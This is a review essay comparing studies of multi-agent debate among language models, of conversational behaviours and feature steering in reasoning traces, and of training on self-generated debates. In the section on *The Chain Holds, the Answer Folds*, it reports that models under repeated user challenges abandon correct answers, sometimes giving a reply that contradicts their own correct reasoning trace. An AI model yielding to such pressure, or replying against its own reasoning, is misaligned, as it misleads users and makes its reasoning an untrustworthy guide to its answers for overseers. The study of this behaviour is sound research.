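A round of debate can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones, so accuracy rises only if more answers are corrected than spoiled. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) counted both kinds of change and measured how much copies of a model improve when they revise their answers without debating.

### Ten copies, with and without company

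In the experiment, ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. Before each revision, a copy saw its own previous answer and the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. The prompt included a warning that the others might be wrong. In one control, the copies revised alone, and in the other they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding anything about the question. All three versions ended with a vote among the ten copies.

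GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger and stranger numbers. MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and econometrics.

| Test and model (% correct) | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard: Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard: Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
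| MMLU-Hard: Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard: Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat revising alone, though it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In five of the six rows, it also did worse than reading about unrelated problems. The other copies therefore contributed little to Qwen's rise from 25.6% to 58.8% on GSM-Hard. Some of that rise probably came from the limits of the first prompt, which asked for at most four lines. A single Qwen answer scored 43.5% when the prompt allowed a longer answer and asked the model to check its work.

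Most of the gaps between debate and revising alone are small. Llama's could easily be due to chance, and Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard shrank to 1.7 points when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 (61.7% for debate, 60.0% alone).

A limit of 350 tokens per answer may explain much of Ministral's gap of almost 28 points between revising alone and debate on GSM-Hard. The published token counts imply an average of about 338 tokens per final-round answer in debate and 253 when revising alone, so many debate answers were probably cut off. The scoring software found a number in nearly all of them, but it may not have been the number the copy would have ended on. In early runs on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, 82% of Ministral's final debate answers stopped before giving a choice. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the lead of revising alone on that test from 26 points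 to 3.

The main results also cover only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a follow-up with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard, while revising alone scored 63.0%. With Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, debate scored slightly lower than revising alone on GSM-Hard (72.0% against 73.6%) and slightly higher on MMLU-Hard (90% against 87%), but the MMLU-Hard test had only 100 questions.

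### Three ways to lose a right answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three failures. A copy may adopt the majority's answer without good reason, the added text may disrupt its correct reasoning, or the final vote may reject a correct answer that some copy still gives. The table gives their measures for the last round of debate. The final column is the share of problems on which at least one copy was right but the vote was wrong.

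| Test and model (%) | Copies matching the previous majority | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answer present but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard: Qwen | 73.4 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard: Ministral | 26.5 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard: Llama | 58.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard: Qwen | 85.5 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard: Ministral | 80.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
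| MMLU-Hard: Llama | 70.2 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 24.3 |

The first column overstates conformity because it also counts copies that held the majority answer all along. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it as the rate at which copies give up their own reasoning for that answer. With Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Hard, 97.4% of copies matched the majority in the last round, but only 2.2% had changed their answers.

Comparing agreement with and without debate gives more convincing evidence of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 79.6% of Llama's copies gave the most common answer after debating, compared with 64.0% after revising alone. On GSM-Hard, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Debate made the copies agree much more without making the group any more accurate, which is what we would expect if they were conforming.

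Ministral had a different problem on GSM-Hard. Its copies abandoned 70% of their right answers in the last round, but they seldom switched to the majority's answer, and they agreed with each other less after debating than when they worked alone. In 100 cases, the group found the right answer by revising alone but not by debating. In 56 of those cases, most of the copies had started the debate with the right answer, so following the majority would have helped. Copies can also abandon right answers without debate. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies abandoned 6.2% of theirs when revising alone, nearly as many as in debate.

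The last column is a poor measure of the harm from debate, because its figures are often higher without debate. On MMLU-Hard, when Llama's copies revised alone, the vote was wrong even though at least one copy had the right answer on 41.7% of questions, compared with 24.3% after debate. Each question has four options, so when ten copies give varied answers, at least one will often be right by luck.

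### When a round lowers accuracy

Whether a round helps depends on how many debaters are right to begin with, as well as on how often they change their minds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a simple formula. Let p be the share of debaters who are right, a the chance that a wrong debater switches to the right answer, and b the chance that a right debater switches to a wrong one. After one round, the expected share who are right is

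p + (1 − p)a − pb.

This is lower than p whenever p is greater than a / (a + b).

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A group that starts with an accuracy of 0.5 gains 0.15 and loses 0.05, so it rises to 0.6. A group that starts at 0.9 gains only 0.03 and loses 0.09, so it falls to 0.84, even though each wrong debater is three times as likely to change as each right one. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 0.75. The same debate procedure can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test but lower it on an easy one.

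The formula also shows that Qwen's copies made no net gain on MMLU-Hard, although Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret their figures as a gain for individual copies that the vote then cancelled. The copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. But about 60% of the copies were right to begin with, so the corrections added 7.6 points (18.9% of 40) and the abandoned answers subtracted 7.7 (12.9% of 60).

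Average accuracy stays the same in the counting theory, but this formula allows a round of debate to raise or lower it. The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other debaters are right, but in real debates they do. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that models in a right majority still had the right answer after discussion more than 97% of the time. Models in a wrong majority ended up with the right answer much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%.

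If debaters mostly follow the majority, groups that start mostly right improve and groups that start mostly wrong get worse, which is the opposite of the formula's pattern. So the formula is better for explaining the result of a round whose rates are known than for predicting a new debate.

### What predicts a good outcome

Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. Usually three different models each proposed a role for every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers after each discussion, and voted on each role at the end.

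The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The models did not try revising their answers alone, so some of the gain may come from working through each puzzle again, one character at a time. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, also settled any role on which the group had no majority.

Wu and colleagues ran a regression on 745 debates to find out what predicted the share of roles a group got right. The strongest predictor was the models' accuracy before the debate. Other things being equal, groups that started 10 points higher finished about 6 points higher. Groups that began without a clear majority finished 8.5 points higher, perhaps because there was no early consensus to follow. Adding a second pass through the discussion, taking up the characters in a different order, or showing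 confidence scores made no significant difference.

An extra debater was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, but this is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the larger groups were made by adding the strongest model. In general, a group's performance was roughly limited by the ability of its best member, and variety didn't make up for having only weak models.

Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Debaters who acted on highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while those who didn't were usually right less than 55% of the time. This suggests good arguments matter, but if DeepSeek-R1 could work out part of the puzzle itself, it may simply have given higher ratings to arguments for the right answer.

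### Two reasoning models that helped each other

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) provides stronger evidence in favour of debate. It tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first, and the other looked for flaws in that answer. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, they exchanged up to two more replies. Either model could change its answer.

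In one example, talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution, and among those admitted their correlation is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects effort in this group. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation is strong. Qwen3 replied that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, since those with less talent must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 agreed and changed its answer to no, which is correct.

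| Model and questions (% correct) | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all questions | 84.2 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all questions | 78.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3, counterfactual questions | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, counterfactual questions | 67.9 | 80.0 |

When the models disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it turned wrong. The largest gains were on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. These were also the hardest questions for both models. Both finished above the 84.2% that Qwen3, the stronger model, scored before debating, so the weaker model wasn't just copying it.

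When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the debate only has to identify which one. This is easier than most of the tasks on which copies of one model did badly. A third independent answer could also have settled the disagreement, but Vamosi did not compare debate with a vote.

It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed. About 23% of DeepSeek-R1's replies during debate were 100 characters or shorter, and some were just "yes" or "no". In those cases Qwen3 may have found its own mistake after learning only that another model disagreed. Both models were more likely to concede when the other expressed high confidence, which helps only if confident answers are more often correct.

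### Teaching debaters when to be confident

Unless a model is specially trained, its stated confidence gives other debaters little indication of whether its answer is right. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first round on GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen that answered correctly gave an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100, and copies that answered incorrectly gave 97.6. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to state their confidence more accurately and to consider the confidence of other debaters.

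Their debaters score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. In training, the software converts the score to a probability w and rewards the model in proportion to log(w) if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one, while a confidence of 0.5 gives −0.69 either way. A model therefore gets the highest reward on average by reporting its true chance of being right. A second part of the reward depends on whether the revised answer is right, which encourages the model to use the other debaters' scores.

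The table compares this training with Zhu's other change, which was to start debates from varied answers. The scores are averages over GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

| Method (average over six tests, %) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
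| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Each change brought debate from below the vote to slightly above it. Training on confidence helped more than varied answers did, and its benefit carried over to GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training. Combining the two changes added half a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

Some of the improvement may come from training in general. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only right answers and started from varied answers, Llama averaged 70.0%, less than a point below the version with confidence, though Qwen averaged only 74.0%. They compared the trained debaters with a vote among untrained copies, but training might have improved a vote too, so these results don't show that the trained models needed to debate.

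### Choosing who reads whom

Another remedy is to stop a debater from reading answers that are likely to mislead it. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) left the language models unchanged and trained a small controller called DEAR. After each round, DEAR selects which of the other answers each debater reads. It also sets each debater's sampling temperature. The controller isn't told which answers are right, and bases its choices on how similar the debaters' conclusions and reasoning are.

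In one debate, three copies of the model had to say how many loops a physics diagram contained. The estimate of the diagram's size included the factor 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three, but two of the copies said six. The controller had the correct copy check its work alone, so it didn't read the two wrong answers as it would have in an ordinary debate. The other two copies each read both of the other answers. One found its mistake in that round and the other in the next, so all three ended with the right answer.

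The researchers measured conformity only among debaters outside the majority. Harmful conformity is the share of correct minority answers that change to the majority's wrong answer in the next round. Beneficial correction is the share of wrong minority answers that change to the majority's correct answer. These measures are better than counting every debater that matches the majority, because they count only answers that changed. The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR, using three copies of Qwen3 8B with different personas.

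| Test (%, ordinary debate → DEAR) | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3 → 12.5 | 65.2 → 84.2 | 93.5 → 94.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.4 → 18.3 | 73.9 → 82.5 | 76.3 → 85.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5 → 14.2 | 74.5 → 94.5 | 90.0 → 93.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7 → 18.3 | 79.3 → 86.7 | 68.8 → 80.8 |

In ordinary debate on MATH-500, a copy that was right but outnumbered gave in about half the time. DEAR reduced this to less than a fifth, while outnumbered copies that were wrong changed their answers more often, so the controller didn't simply make all copies less likely to change their answers. On GSM8K, correct copies also gave in much less often, but accuracy hardly changed, probably because the copies seldom disagreed on such easy problems.

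DEAR also scored higher than voting while using fewer tokens. Across four mathematics tests, it averaged 72.3% with about 10,900 tokens per question, while a vote of sixteen answers averaged 66.6% with 23,700. Across four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it averaged 73.7% with 7,600 tokens, compared with 66.9% and 11,900 for the vote. Few debate methods have beaten a vote that used more tokens. These counts exclude training the controller, which took four to five hours on one graphics card.

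Gains this large are surprising for a controller that uses only the similarity between answers. It was trained on questions with known answers, so it may have learned patterns of agreement typical of a particular kind of test. But some of what it learned carried over to another subject. With GPT-4o mini, a controller trained only on science questions scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for one trained on mathematics and 64.8% for ordinary debate.

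## Dialogue inside the reasoning of trained reasoning models

Even when nobody sets up a debate, a reasoning model's trace often includes a line such as "Wait, that can't be right", followed by an objection to what the model has just written. Kim and colleagues argue that such a trace works like a conversation among several viewpoints, and that this is partly why reasoning models are more accurate.

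### Four signs of a conversation

Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Each model wrote out its reasoning for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and following instructions. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in these traces. The last two columns show how much higher the share of traces with each behaviour more than once was for the reasoning models, in percentage points.

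| Behaviour | What Gemini counted | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | A question that the trace later answers | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Change of perspective | A move to a different idea, assumption or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict | Disagreement with an earlier view, or a correction of it | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | Conflicting views combined into one | +19.1 | +34.4 |

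These figures compare the models on the same problems and adjust for the number of words in each trace, so the gaps aren't just due to reasoning traces being longer. Model size doesn't explain the gaps either, since ordinary models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters all showed little of this behaviour.

Conflict is the behaviour closest to a debate, and R1 showed hardly more of it than V3. Kim and colleagues report R1's other three increases in their main text but give this result only in a supplementary table. However, a separate count of social roles favours their view, since expressions of disagreement, antagonism or tension were 16.2 points more common in R1's traces.

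The categories are also broad enough to cover much of what a mathematician working alone would write. A phrase like "Let's try X? This gives us Y" counts as a question and answer, and any switch to another method counts as a change of perspective.

The same problem affects the claim that traces have several speakers. Gemini also divided each trace among "perspectives" and filled in a personality questionnaire for each one. In one chemistry trace it found five, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions. To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini matched 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. So it can separate real speakers, but a trace might have only one. The prompt told Gemini to treat words like "wait", "but" and "let me check" as possible signs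 of a new voice, so one person correcting a sum would count as two speakers.

To relate these behaviours to accuracy, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the traces. In it, conversational behaviours and social roles directly account for about 7 points of the reasoning models' 26-point advantage in accuracy, and for another point by encouraging habits such as checking and backtracking. The breakdown is rough because the published parts add up to only 14 points. It also rests on correlations, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they changed a language model's behaviour directly.

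### Strengthening one internal feature

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer its working state for that token is a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is called a *feature*. Because few features can be nonzero at once, a feature often responds to something recognisable, such as programming terms or expressions of frustration.

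The autoencoder also learns to rebuild the original state from the active features. It multiplies each feature's fixed direction by how active the feature is, then adds up the results. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so researchers have to work this out afterwards. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) compares features to unlabeled detectors and cautions that they may not cover everything the model represents.

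To *steer* a model, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's state while it writes:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the original state, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength. If a state had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction was (0.6, −0.8), a strength of 10 would change the state to (8, −7). A negative strength moves the state in the opposite direction. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

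Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of the model's middle layers. For each feature, they collected about 50 passages of ordinary text that activated it and used a Gemini model to classify each passage as conversational or not. They kept features that appeared mostly in conversation and near the start of a sentence. From these they chose number 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!", because earlier research had linked expressions of surprise to shifts in perspective. Gemini labelled the feature a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of its passages were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

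The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model solved 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. At +15 and −15, the steering was too strong and accuracy fell. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours, even after adjusting for length.

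### More conversation or more attempts?

The gain may also come from trying and checking more combinations. In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a single paragraph, used numbers it hadn't been given and got the wrong answer. With steering, it tried one combination after another until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Across all the puzzles, steering added an average of 5.8 checks of a result against the target.

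The accuracy figures don't adjust for this extra work. If the unsteered model made several independent attempts, each with a 27.1% chance of success, and kept any equation that reached the target, it would solve 1 − 0.729² = 47% of the puzzles with two attempts and 1 − 0.729³ = 61% with three. These estimates are optimistic because some puzzles are harder than others, so a second attempt would often fail where the first did. Still, two or three extra attempts might account for much of the gain. Kim and colleagues didn't compare steering with repeated sampling or with a longer, non-conversational trace.

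To check that steering in general doesn't raise accuracy, the researchers compared feature 30939, the surprise feature, with 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features drawn at random, each tested on 16 puzzles. The surprise feature raised accuracy by 27.7 points, far more than either group did, so most of its gain came from something particular to that feature. Conversational features beat non-conversational ones by 4.2 points on average. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers required the conversational features to appear near the start of a sentence but did not require this of the others. Words that open sentences, such as "But" or "Wait", may affect reasoning whether or not they sound conversational.

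A feature's label can be misleading too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were much more active in reasoning than in other text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text that involved no reasoning. Another model wrote counterexamples for the rest, and no feature reliably tracked reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" may only make the model write the word more often.

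Their finding offers a simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy, though they didn't test feature 30939 and the rise itself still stands. After a model writes "Wait", the most natural continuation is often a doubt or a new attempt, because that is what follows the word in its training data. A verbal habit could therefore produce useful checking without any simulated speakers.

Steered traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even at the same length, which Kim and colleagues see as evidence of multiple voices. But the model that sorted the features put 15,436 of them, nearly half, under expertise. With a category that broad, a trace that tries more approaches would probably activate more expertise features whether or not it had more voices.

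### Training with a reward for accuracy

In a third set of experiments, Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational behaviour appears when training doesn't directly reward it. They used reinforcement learning to train the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflicts and questions with answers became more common throughout. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely increased.

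In a trace from step 40, the model lists possible equations one after another. By step 120, it uses "we", writes "Again, no luck", suggests trying negative numbers, and ends by suggesting that the puzzle might be impossible. Gemini attributed this later trace to two speakers, one who tries combinations and one who assesses how the search is going.

The labels for this trace show how loosely the method defines dialogue. In the trace's first passage, the model tries four combinations and notes each time that the result isn't 14, the target. Gemini counted this as four questions with answers, four changes of perspective and four conflicts, as well as four checks. So the increase during training may largely have been in trial and error, an obvious way to solve Countdown. It is still interesting that a reward for accuracy alone produced it.

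Kim and colleagues also tested whether practice with dialogue speeds up learning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of the model to imitate 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solve a Countdown puzzle, and another copy to imitate monologues containing solutions to the same puzzles. A larger Qwen model wrote both sets, and all the solutions were correct.

| Accuracy during reinforcement learning (%) | After dialogues | After monologues |
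|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

The early advantage is clear, but it may not last. The Qwen model that had no such practice eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. The paper is inconsistent about whether the monologue version also caught up. In the main text, the dialogue models have higher final accuracy, but according to a figure caption, the two versions eventually converge. Practice on Countdown dialogues also sped up learning on a different task, judging whether political claims were true. That comparison was only with a model that had no practice, so monologues might have helped just as much.

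In the published examples, the characters in the dialogue reach 20 instead of 32 and have to recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the right equation. A model that learns from the dialogues therefore sees mistakes and recoveries as well as conversation. A monologue with the same mistakes would have been a better control. In Shu and colleagues' DialogueReason, training a stronger model to reason in dialogue slightly lowered its accuracy on single questions, which is another reason for caution.

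### Which behaviours go with right answers?

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied a similar question with more models and more kinds of task. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained to reason and some not. Three of the six tests used text alone and three also used images. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers then calculated what they call *lift*:

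lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Three behaviours were much more common in reasoning models. Depending on the test, they corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of traces, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They considered alternatives in 22–52%, compared with 4–18%, and voiced uncertainty in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%. Both groups were about equally likely to show confidence that matched the strength of their reasoning.

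The second column of the table gives the lift across all the text traces. The last two columns come from a separate test of two versions of Qwen3 4B. The models answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times so that the researchers could compare traces for the same question.

| Behaviour (difference in accuracy, points) | All text traces | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
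|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 (not significant) |
| Voicing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 (not significant) | −9.4 |
| Well-matched confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

The figures for all traces partly reflect how hard the questions were. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones. The model voices doubt on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, but the doubt doesn't affect its answers. Its accuracy is 47% when it voices doubt and 75% when it doesn't, a lift of −28 points. In the same-question test, which avoids this problem, voiced uncertainty made almost no difference for the reasoning model, while self-correction was associated with much higher accuracy.

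Nyandwi and colleagues also found that self-correction matters most after a mistake. Among traces in which GPT-4o found a flaw, those with self-correction were 39 points more accurate than those without. This helps explain why the overall lift from self-correction is modest, because a model that makes no mistakes has nothing to correct. For models that handle images, the lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion.

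The figures for well-matched confidence deserve less trust, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled the traces. Accuracy on text questions was 99.6% when it labelled the confidence well matched and 20.0% when it did not. This gap suggests that the label partly reflects whether the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o seldom gave this label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor. However, GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. Access to the answer probably affected the labels for self-correction and uncertainty less, since these usually show up in plain phrases such as "let's start over" or "I'm not sure".

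A small experiment tested the effect of doubt more directly by telling the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. When the researchers told it instead to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right framework and notice missing information, the scores rose to 90.6% and 62.0%. On GPQA, neither prompt made a significant difference. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the gains can't be credited to confidence alone, but the results suggest that constant hesitation is harmful.

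### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies found that reasoning models question and revise their work more than ordinary models do. Their findings conflict mainly on changes of approach. Kim and colleagues count these among the behaviours that help explain reasoning models' accuracy, but Nyandwi and colleagues found that considering alternatives had almost no connection with right answers.

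On other points, the two studies disagree less than they appear to. Corrections, which Kim and colleagues count as conflict, were associated with higher accuracy in both. Voiced uncertainty isn't one of Kim's four behaviours, although the same analysis includes it among the negative social roles. The labelling procedures also differed. Gemini counted conversational behaviours from the trace alone, while GPT-4o was also given the question and the correct answer.

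The studies also measure different things. Nyandwi's lift describes which traces tend to be right, but a low lift doesn't prove that a behaviour is useless, because a model may try alternatives mainly when it is already struggling, as in the example with easy and hard questions. Kim's steering experiment changed the behaviour and measured the result, which is better evidence of cause, but only for a single feature of one small model on one puzzle.

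The choice of puzzle probably matters a great deal. In Countdown, as in Stav's satisfiability problems, the model can check any attempt with a short calculation, so more attempts and more doubts are likely to help. They may help less on a task like LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments on which the ordinary models in Nyandwi's study scored 58.4% and the reasoning models 54.1%.

### Reflection that loses the right answer

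A model can also commit to the correct answer at some point in its reasoning trace but end with a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this *answer drift*. In two examples from the 2025 AIME competition, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model found the solution, kept trying other approaches and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer.

To find out what unproductive reflection looks like, Lee and colleagues ran simple text searches on 960 of Nemotron's traces from the 2024 AIME. They sorted the traces into five groups by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group. Right and wrong traces differed most clearly in how often the model recalculated numbers it had already found. Among the shortest traces, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones. Phrases of hesitation appeared about once every 200 words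 in both, which agrees with Nyandwi's same-question result for the reasoning model. But the groups mix different problems, so some of the extra recalculation may be a sign of a hard problem rather than a cause of failure.

Lee and colleagues then used drift to improve training. Standard reinforcement learning gives every token in a trace the same credit, so when the final answer is wrong, it also penalises any steps that led to a right answer earlier. Their method, DASH, splits the trace at each point where the model commits to an answer. If the correct answer is 17 and the trace goes from 12 to 17 to 15, DASH credits the stretch that led to 17 and penalises the stretch that led to 15. It gives less credit each time the model repeats a right answer, which discourages repeated confirmation.

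Across four mathematics tests, the best version of DASH averaged 59.5%, compared with 58.1% for the same training without DASH and 55.7% before this training. The gain over ordinary training is small, and on the 2025 AIME the score fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The change in behaviour was clearer. The model abandoned its approach 41% less often but pointed out contradictions in its own work 13% more often, in traces of about the same length. This somewhat supports the idea that internal disagreement can be useful if the model settles it before starting again.

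### A right trace with a wrong reply

Even when a model's reasoning ends on the right answer, its reply may not follow it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included expressing doubt, appealing to experts or to what most people think, and suggesting a particular wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3 32B had correctly answered that tonsillar tissue is commonly found between two folds at the back of the mouth, which was option C. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in its reasoning trace and concluded that the answer was C, but gave D in its reply.

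Li and colleagues took each question that the model first got right and later got wrong, and checked the trace where the answer first changed. Qwen3 can run with or without a separate reasoning trace, so they could compare the two modes. When there was no separate trace, they used whatever reasoning appeared in the reply.

| Qwen3 32B | How often right answers turned wrong (%) | Reasoning still right at the first change (%) |
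|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, thinking on | 12.0 | 50.7 |
| General knowledge, thinking off | 30.1 | 12.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking on | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking off | 37.1 | 14.6 |

Thinking made the model much less likely to give in, but when it did, its reasoning had reached the right answer about half the time. The share was similar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on MMLU-Pro, at 52.9%, but only 17 of its answers changed. For Qwen3 on GSM8K it was 32% of 25 cases, perhaps because the last line of a calculation is already the answer, so the reply is less likely to differ from it.

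Conformity to a user, as opposed to other debaters, limits what an internal debate can achieve, because better arguments in the trace won't help if the model then gives the answer the user seems to want. It also makes the trace an imperfect guide to how the model arrived at its reply, which matters for any study that explains accuracy by counting what traces contain.

The mismatch between trace and reply seems to arise very late. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the trace, and in 84% of the mismatched cases the correct letter was the most likely. They then had the model rewrite its reply to agree with its trace whenever the two differed. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the replies it changed but turned 56% from right to wrong, lowering accuracy by 2.6 points. They attribute this to the fact that a trace written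 under pressure also contains the user's wrong answer, which the model often used when it rewrote the reply.

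## Training a model on its own debates

Debate adds computation to every question a user asks. Training a model on its own debates moves most of that computation to the training stage. Copies of the model debate a set of practice questions, software takes the majority answer as the label, and developers train the model to reach that answer in a single pass, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The method is reasonable if the majority is right more often than a single copy, because the model then learns from labels slightly more accurate than its own answers.

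### From a debate to a training signal

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, developed a method of this kind at Meta, called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). It has four steps:

1. Three copies of a model debate each practice question, with one revision.
2. The software takes the most common revised answer as the consensus.
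3. It sorts the three revised solutions into a majority group, which reached the consensus, and a minority group, which didn't.
4. Training makes the majority's reasoning more probable relative to the minority's.

The researchers tried several ways of doing the last step. Training the model to imitate majority solutions helped little. Rewarding new answers that matched the consensus worked better, and methods that contrast whole solutions usually worked best. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairs a majority solution with a minority one and reduces the quantity

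loss = −log σ(β(A − B)).

Here A is the change in the majority solution's log-probability since training began, B is the same change for the minority solution, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If A is 2 and B is −8, it falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on A − B, so a model can reduce it just by making minority solutions less likely, which is mostly what happened in MACA's training runs.

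### Gains under a tight token limit

Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on 1,500 questions from each test and evaluated them on 500 others. The table shows accuracy before and after training with DPO.

| Model (% correct, before → after) | MATH: one answer | MATH: debate | GSM8K: one answer | GSM8K: debate |
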